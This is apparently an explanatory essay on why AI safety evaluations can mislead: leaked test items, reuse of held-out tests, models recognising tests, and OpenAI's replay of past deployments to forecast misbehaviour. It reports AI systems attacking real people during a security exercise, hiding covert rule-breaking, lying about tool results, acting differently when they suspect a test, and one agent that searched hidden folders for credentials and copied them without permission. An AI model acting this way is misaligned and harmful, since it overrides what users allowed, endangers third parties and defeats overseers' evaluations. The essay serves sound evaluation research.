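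Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones. A drop in scores after rewording is a warning sign of a leak, but a steady score doesn't rule one out. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The models' high scores fell to almost nothing when the researchers reworded the problems. In Singh's experiment, by contrast, exposure helped nearly as much after rewording (3.2 to 10.3 points). His models were at least twenty times as large and had to learn only which of four answers was right, whereas the small models had to reproduce whole solutions.

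Evaluators can miss the effect of a leak even when they compare the old items with a well-matched new set. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and its score rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model did not improve on a related test, but that test was so hard for it that an improvement might not have shown. An evaluator who compared the two halves of MuSR would have found no gap and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. Evaluators should also test the same behaviour in an unfamiliar form. If the old tasks were about passwords in a terminal, the new ones might be about patient records in a hospital's booking system.

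### When the developer has used the scores

A matched set can also reveal the effect of adaptive reuse, which can inflate a score even if the model has never seen an item. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would behave safely on 90% of all possible items. On a test of 500 items, chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.34 points.

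The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will score about 92.5% although it is no better than the others. With 100 versions the inflation would be about 3.4 points. With 20 versions and 5,000 items it would be only 0.8. (Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so their scores usually vary less than this, and the inflation is smaller.)

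Choosing among versions is a bigger problem when passing requires a run with no incidents. Suppose all 20 versions take an unauthorised action in 1 task in 1,000, so the running claim is false for all of them. Each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an incident. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a way to use the same held-out data many times. Analysts can use the training data freely, but they can consult the held-out data only through a program. For each idea they submit, the program compares the results on the two datasets. If the results are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it gives an answer with just enough random error to hide the influence of any single item. Analysts can ask an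 enormous number of questions, but the guarantee fails if too many of their ideas are overfitted to the training data.

A simpler method in the same paper limits how much the developer learns from each test. An outside evaluator keeps the tasks secret and tells the developer only whether each version had a clean run. The developer keeps submitting versions until one passes. Until then, every answer has been "no", which doesn't help the developer fit the next version to particular tasks. The chance that any of 20 bad versions passes is therefore at most 20 times the chance for one. Doubling the tasks from 3,000 to 6,000 is enough to allow 20 attempts, because a single bad version then has only a 0.25% chance of a clean run, and the chance that any of the 20 passes is at most 5%. Because the developer doesn't find out what went wrong, it would need separate practice tasks for repairs.

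Reusing a test may do less damage than this theory suggests. Researchers had tuned image-recognition systems against the ImageNet test for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, not that the systems had adapted to the old ones. Systems that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by larger margins, whereas gains from adapting to the old images should have shrunk.

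That result is only partly reassuring about language models, because they can pick up test items from the web as well as adapt to scores. Developers also now use test items to search for the instructions that get the best results from a model, which is a new form of the selection problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting the items repeatedly, using one part to choose the instructions and the other to measure how well they work. This corrects for instructions that scored well by luck, but not for leaked items.

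### The SWE-bench audits

Two audits of coding tests in 2026 found problems that safety evaluators should also look for. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 real faults in public software projects, and hidden tests check each repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the official repair, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the model it was questioning. All three models could reproduce official repairs or exact details of the problem text for some problems. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification code.

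Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed to solve, and judged 59.4% of them seriously faulty. The share among all 500 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked out the ones that caused trouble. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned. A leak helps more on faulty problems like this, because a model that has memorized the name will pass while an equally able model fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a reference to a later release of the software, which contained the unstated detail the tests were checking for.

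OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. Later that year, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. This second audit concerned faulty tasks, not leaks. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The models found these solutions during the test, so removing test items from their training data would not have prevented the copying.

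Most of the faults in these coding tests made models look worse than they were, but faults in a safety test can easily make a model look safer than it is. If a set-up error deletes the file containing the tempting password, for example, every model will pass because none can use the password. Safety evaluators should therefore examine a sample of passes as closely as they examine failures.

### How much is known about safety tests

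The leak measurements described so far all come from tests of what models can do, mainly in coding, mathematics and reasoning. Comparable measurements for safety tests are hard to find, and most of the available evidence is indirect.

Public safety tests get used as training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes monitors that detect harmful requests. Their training data included 250 items from AdvBench, 135 from HarmBench and 133 from StrongREJECT, all public safety tests. The researchers properly kept these separate from their test items, but a developer who trained a model on the same collection could no longer rely on the model's scores on those tests.

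The same paper reports that the median refusal rate was 94% for one set of harmful requests and 65% for requests with superficial rewording. A leak would produce this pattern, but so would rewording that made the harm harder to recognise, so the pattern doesn't establish that anything leaked. The same is true of the cases Moshood and colleagues found, in which models refused a request and then complied with a reworded version.

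Some developers of safety training check for overlap. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method, found that one of its comparison datasets shared topics with its safety tests but no exact prompts. Checking for exact prompts would miss paraphrases, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on texts merely similar to the test items barely changed the score, so shared topics may be harmless.

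A leak may raise a safety score by more or less than it raises a coding score. The right response to a harmful request is usually obvious, so knowing the official answer may help less, but a model could also learn to refuse anything written in the style of a well-known test, which might be enough to pass every item. Until someone runs an experiment like Singh's on safety tasks, an evaluator who suspects a leak should rely on the model's results on new items and treat its results on the old ones as accommodated evidence.

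### Keeping a test private

Outside evaluators often keep their items secret so that developers cannot train on them. This is difficult when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the evaluator has to send every item to those servers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tried OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, and held back the fully private one, for this reason. Developers also don't want to hand over a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' secrets in particular.

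An evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to record the items, although she usually can't verify that it has kept the promise. It is safer to divide the private items into batches, use one batch per model, and treat a batch as exposed once it has been through the developer's servers. This uses up items quickly, which is expensive when each one is a long agent task.

Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check. They could examine the SWE-bench tasks because the tasks were public, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the cases in SWE-bench Pro unsolvable. If the tasks had been private, outsiders would have had to trust the people who wrote them. When a safety test is private, a developer that fails it can't see whether the tasks were fair, and a customer can't see whether they resemble its own work.

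Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the items after the test and writing replacements. If reviewers find nothing wrong with 50 randomly chosen items, it is unlikely that more than about 6% of the full set is faulty, because the chance of drawing 50 sound items from such a set is below 5%. The sample must be random, because otherwise the evaluators could publish only their best items. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole set before testing, so that anyone who later gets access can confirm that it hasn't changed.

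Users of any test, public or private, need to know which of these checks have been done. Angulo and colleagues had coders examine 41 documents that reported or described evaluations, and none dealt with all five ways a score can be inflated. The disclosure form they propose has a separate entry for each way and allows "unknown" as an answer, which will often be the only honest one when nobody outside the company can search the model's training data.

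## Checking whether the model recognises the test

Suppose an evaluator writes 3,000 new tasks for the running claim and keeps them secret, so they can't have leaked and nobody can have tuned the model against them. The model may still recognise them as a test, because it has learned what tests look like and the kind of situation is familiar even though the details are new. A real customer's folder is usually cluttered with old drafts and half-finished work, whereas the evaluator's folder contains six tidy files, one of which holds an administrator's password that the model needs to continue the task.

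*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic published in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering web-research questions and noticed that they were extremely specific and combined many conditions. It suspected that it was taking a benchmark and guessed which one.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Discussions of it often merge three questions: whether the model can tell a test from real work, whether it says so, and whether it behaves differently as a result. A model might identify most tests when asked but never consider the question unprompted. It might also remark that a task looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. The running claim depends only on whether behaviour changes, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

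### Asking the model

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked best from a list of 20. The model answered these questions about each transcript, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score.

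The results are AUROC values, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The values ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found weaker recognition of tests in 37 open models, which anyone can download. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, and size made much less difference.

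Four open models in EvalDetectBench scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The two studies used different transcripts, so their figures don't contradict each other, but EvalDetectBench may also have been easier. Its test transcripts are mostly short questions and answers, while many of its real ones are coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well just by spotting exam-style questions. Nayan and colleagues checked for this shortcut with prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

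The UK AI Security Institute avoided the problem by keeping the tasks the same. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks from their co-workers' real sessions with Anthropic's coding agent and had another model restage them in a simulated workplace. Given a real session and a staged one, most models picked out the staged one less than half the time, and the best managed 62%. But the models could still recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the tasks were unusual even though the simulated workplace was convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. This makes the running claim harder to test, because the tasks most likely to reveal a reckless model are also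 the most unusual.

Asking has several weaknesses. The question itself may suggest a test to the model, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Answers also depend on the question's wording. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never said "test" when asked about the motive behind a transcript, but usually did when asked where the same transcript came from. The score also depends on which models wrote the real transcripts, because every model judged those written by Claude models to be more like real use.

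A model may also act against what it says when asked about its situation. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, and referred to them as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the episode in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that its target was a real person on the real internet. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it resume the task instead of asking, it continued the attack in every sample.

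### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Souly and colleagues found such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3% of their scenarios when it reasoned first, and from an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK institute for two successive models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who read only the remarks would have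 concluded that the newer model was less aware.

Outsiders often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, which loses more of the evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* examined models trained to write code in a particular style whenever they thought they were being tested. The style appeared almost only when the model had also mentioned a test in its reasoning. This pattern did not hold when the models had to answer without reasoning first. The result is encouraging for models that reason at length, but it comes from a few specially trained models.

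### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognises a test. They record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and fit a simple classifier called a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best point in each network, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses stated no awareness of being tested. Prompts that the probe marked as test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing (the correlation never exceeded 0.19).

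A probe may be detecting something other than recognition. Heidari and colleagues compared real chats with benchmark questions, which differ in subject and style as well as in purpose. To check whether such tools detect recognition itself, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They tried to predict from the model's activations whether the sign would appear. On four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661, and the best tool of any kind had 0.717. On one set, no tool did clearly better than chance.

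These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers picked the best tools after seeing the scores. They also provide little evidence about agent work. The model used its sign mainly for exam-style questions. In two agent tests, it used the sign in at most 6.3% of runs, even when told that it was being evaluated.

Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's activations into words. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, its output showed signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a test of destructive coding actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved differently when those signs were present.

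### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2025 with models trained to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The training reduced covert actions in tests but also made the models reason more about being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they inserted more of it.

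Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the improvement came at least partly from the models' awareness of being tested. They add that even without that awareness, a test differs from real work in many ways, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would act covertly in deployment.

Other studies differ on how far this result generalises. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes work in which the UK institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that stated awareness inflates safety scores in newer open models. But Donnelly and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

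Nayan and colleagues tested the effect by changing how they presented 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess their response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. An evaluator who compared only the original and graded versions would have attributed the drop to the models recognising a test, even though telling them that the situation was real lowered compliance by about the same amount.

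In a separate experiment, the researchers changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations directly. Pushing them towards the model's internal pattern for "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it by a similar amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. This model therefore behaved worse when its activations indicated a test, which is the opposite of what Apollo Research and OpenAI found.

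One explanation is that "being tested" covers several beliefs with different effects. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but it may conclude that nothing it does can hurt anyone if it thinks its surroundings are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues saw signs of both beliefs. Mythos 5 often justified continuing its attack by saying that its targets were simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the same replays, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. A similar mixture of beliefs could explain why the six OpenAI models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable real use.

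Recognising a test can change a model's safety-relevant behaviour, but nobody can predict the size or even the direction of the change for a new model. An evaluator can't infer it from how good the model is at recognising tests either. When Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of test awareness and its effects, only 1 of the 15 correlations was significant. In that one, models that were better at identifying tests were less affected by how a harmful request was presented.

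### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the difference between how often a model does something in test-like conditions and how often it does the same thing in conditions like deployment:

differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in deployment-like conditions.

In their example, a model deceives its users in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will do so in no more than 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

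They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose half of an evaluation looks like a test and half looks like real work. One model always behaves safely in the first half and never in the second, while another behaves safely half the time in both. Both score 50%, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. More runs of the same mixture would not distinguish the two models. The evaluator has to record which runs looked like tests and report the two halves separately.

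Even a tiny differential can make the running claim false. If the model takes an unauthorised action in 0.5 tasks per 1,000 when tested, a differential of −0.5 per 1,000 is enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, an evaluator would need about 47,000 tasks in each condition. Few evaluators can run that many, but they can work out the worst-case effect of recognition.

### Adjusting the running claim

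An evaluator can treat recognised tasks like leaked ones. If the model recognises 80% of the 3,000 tasks and, in the worst case, behaves well on all of them, only 600 informative tasks remain. With a method that notices half of all unauthorised actions (d = 0.5), the chance of a clean run at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 0.22 to

0.9995^600 ≈ 0.74.

A model that breaks the claim would probably pass.

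| Share of tasks recognised | Tasks that can reveal a problem | Chance of a clean run (d = 0.5) | Total tasks needed to bring that chance down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.22 | about 6,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.47 | about 12,000 |
| 80% | 600 | 0.74 | about 30,000 |
| 95% | 150 | 0.93 | about 120,000 |

The 0.74 is an upper bound because it assumes that recognition has the largest possible effect on a model that behaves better when tested. If recognition only halved the rate of unauthorised actions, the chance of a clean run would be about 0.41. If recognition had no effect, the chance would still be 0.22.

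The bound also assumes that the 600 unrecognised tasks are a fair sample of customers' work. They may not be, because tasks with an obvious temptation are the easiest to recognise as tests. If the model recognised every task with a missing password, little could go wrong in the remaining 600, and a clean run on them would be even weaker evidence of safety than the bound implies.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence less if it also mistakes real work for tests. Suppose it took 80% of customers' tasks for tests and behaved perfectly in those. To reach an overall rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to take an unauthorised action in 5 of every 1,000 tasks it thought were real. The chance of it taking no unauthorised action in the 600 test tasks it didn't recognise would then be 0.995^600, or about 0.05. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how often the model suspects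 a test in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model said it was being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests where users tried to talk the model out of its safety rules.

### What the evaluator can do about it

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and replaying the openings of real conversations helps a great deal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, with this method, models showed signs of recognising the test no more than 2.6 times as often as they did in production, compared with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional tests of a model's conduct. Evaluators can also measure realism directly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) shows a judge one test transcript and one real transcript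 and counts how often the judge mistakes the test for the real one. Because some real sessions also look odd, it compares each test with the real session it started from.

Making a test more realistic can lower the number of failures as well as raise it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour cut measured sabotage to almost nothing. The nudges may have caused most of the sabotage. The changes may also have made the test less severe by giving the models fewer reasons to misbehave. Changing the setting and the nudges separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

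If recognition remains common, the evaluator can report results by degree of recognition. She might sort the tasks into those where the model mentioned a test unprompted, those it identified as tests only when asked, and those it took for real work. She would then give the number of tasks and unauthorised actions in each group. She should define the groups before seeing the results. A difference between the groups would not prove that recognition caused it, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

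Failures should still be counted when the model recognises the task as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. Such descriptions can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

The evaluator can also make a weaker claim. With 600 informative tasks and d = 0.5, a clean run supports "fewer than 1 task in 100" about as well as 6,000 informative tasks would support "fewer than 1 in 1,000". Vishwarupe and colleagues propose reporting the original claim and the restricted one side by side, with the reason for the change. In their scheme, a finding that a model can do something still holds if the model recognises the test, at least for the test conditions. A claim about how often it does something in deployment becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below a limit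 may be false. If nobody can build a realistic comparison, they count the claim as undetermined.

Some evaluators have already declined to draw a conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on an Anthropic model's conduct because the model so often said it was being tested.

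## Using past deployments to predict the next one

A model is less likely to suspect a test when the material comes from real work, and developers have plenty of it in the records of earlier models. They can use these old records to predict how a new model will behave after release. Suppose a developer takes 3,000 tasks that customers gave to version 6 of its model and gives them to version 7, which it hasn't released. Version 7 takes an unauthorised action in 2 of them. The developer can then forecast that version 7 will do so in about 7 of every 10,000 tasks after release, and the rate observed after release could show that the forecast was wrong.

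In deployment replay, evaluators give a new model the opening of a real past conversation or task and examine what it does next. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation and published a detailed study of it in June 2026. Some of the replayed conversations may be in the new model's training data, because OpenAI replays only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. If this made the replayed answers better than the real ones, the developer could find out after release by comparing the forecast of how often a behavior would occur with the real rate, which an ordinary test doesn't allow.

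### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of messages from recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts off everything after each message, including the old model's answer.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
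3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers for each listed kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.9 of every 100,000 answers in real use. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2's users, the rate was 25.1, so OpenAI forecast a rise. The forecast was right about the direction but underestimated the increase, as GPT-5.4's rate in real use was 39.0.

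The study covered four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The sample excluded business accounts, employees, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of the models' use.

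### Which forecasts came before the results

OpenAI reconstructed its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use for months. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which have three versions, were predictions in the ordinary sense. OpenAI registered the first version on 6 March 2026, which the paper says was before release. (The paper's measurement dates imply a release on 5 March, so the order may depend on the time zone.) OpenAI then made the replays more realistic and registered a second version on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. After looking, the team found two mistakes in the figures it had used for comparison and corrected them in the third version.

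The team compared its forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rate of each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covers only nine kinds of forbidden content. The p-values give the chance of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if replay were no better.

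| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Replay did better than the previous model's rate | Replay did better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Registered on 20 April, before anyone saw the results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the team saw the results | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

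The forecasts registered in March did not clearly beat either method. The impressive 0.006 in April depended partly on a mistake that weakened the difficult-prompt estimates. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all three versions, especially as both corrections hurt its own method. The paper says that nobody should treat the last comparison with difficult prompts as confirmation.

Even if replay clearly beat the difficult prompts at predicting real-world rates, that would be little evidence that replay predicts well. The team converted scores on the difficult prompts into real-world rates by fitting a separate line for each category to results from three earlier models. A line has two adjustable numbers, so fitting it to three points leaves little protection against overfitting. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the difficult prompts, and the line predicted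 a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

### Direction and size

OpenAI's best-known result is about the direction of change. Among forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for difficult prompts. Nine of the 13 cases come from the reconstructed forecasts. In three cases, all involving extremism, the difficult prompts produced no bad answers from either the old or the new model, and OpenAI counted each tie as a miss. Without those cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and difficult prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less, replay was right in 8 and difficult prompts in 9.

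OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of exact misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

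OpenAI's registered comparison used a score that penalises a forecast according to how surprising it makes the result. If p is the forecast rate and q is the real one, the loss per answer is

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)].

A lower loss is better, and on average a forecaster does best by reporting the rate they expect. Because common kinds of misbehaviour affect the total most, the comparison between replay and GPT-5.2's rates depended almost entirely on three categories. Per 100,000 answers, replay's loss was 97 lower on lying about tools, 100 higher on fabricated facts and 57 higher on calculator hacking (a kind of deception involving the browser). The other 17 categories together added about 5. Because so few categories decided the result, replay's higher total loss is only weak evidence that it is no better than repeating old rates.

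Replay can predict changes that the old rate misses. For example, the real rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replay had forecast 198. Replay came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is bound to be badly wrong in categories that change this much. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be, so a developer can't use replay only where it works best.

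Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the replay and the real service, rather than from changes in what users asked. The team checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

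### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking". This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in these ChatGPT deployments, and an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But the team ran the audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so they consider the result only limited evidence that the audit would detect other new faults.

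For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. A fault at that rate should appear about 20 times in that many conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is only 0.5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least 10 times, and catching one known fault isn't enough to establish that. The team could measure how often the audit misses such faults by planting known ones in some of the transcripts.

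Replay badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 answers per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

When the team asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts were tests, it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified often came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

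Mentions of being tested appeared in the model's reasoning less often in replays (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggests that this is because tool errors and unexpectedly changed files prompt these mentions, and replays without simulated tools have fewer such errors and changes. If so, the lower figure is a reason for concern, because unexpected tool failures also often lead models to misbehave, and replays with too few failures could underestimate how often models misbehave.

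### Replaying the work of coding agents

The running example is a claim about agent work, which is much harder to replay than chat. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, it gave this model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The original record was useful partly because it included failures, such as a brief service outage.

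The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave an AI judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the simulator may have become good at fooling that particular judge. When OpenAI later used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as both agent and judge, the judge chose the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

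In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a forecast closely relevant to the running claim. Replays of internal coding work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of its internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, the model couldn't read some files, so it searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. The match between the forecast and the monitoring is encouraging, but it isn't a clean success for advance forecasting, because some of the replayed tasks came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using.

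OpenAI reports that when it replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, the model received about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Astra may be better behaved, but some of the drop could also be because OpenAI's graders noticed less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and the graders for coding work rely on a model's written reasoning.

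### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI keeps private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work on the replay method at OpenAI, tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final answer to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

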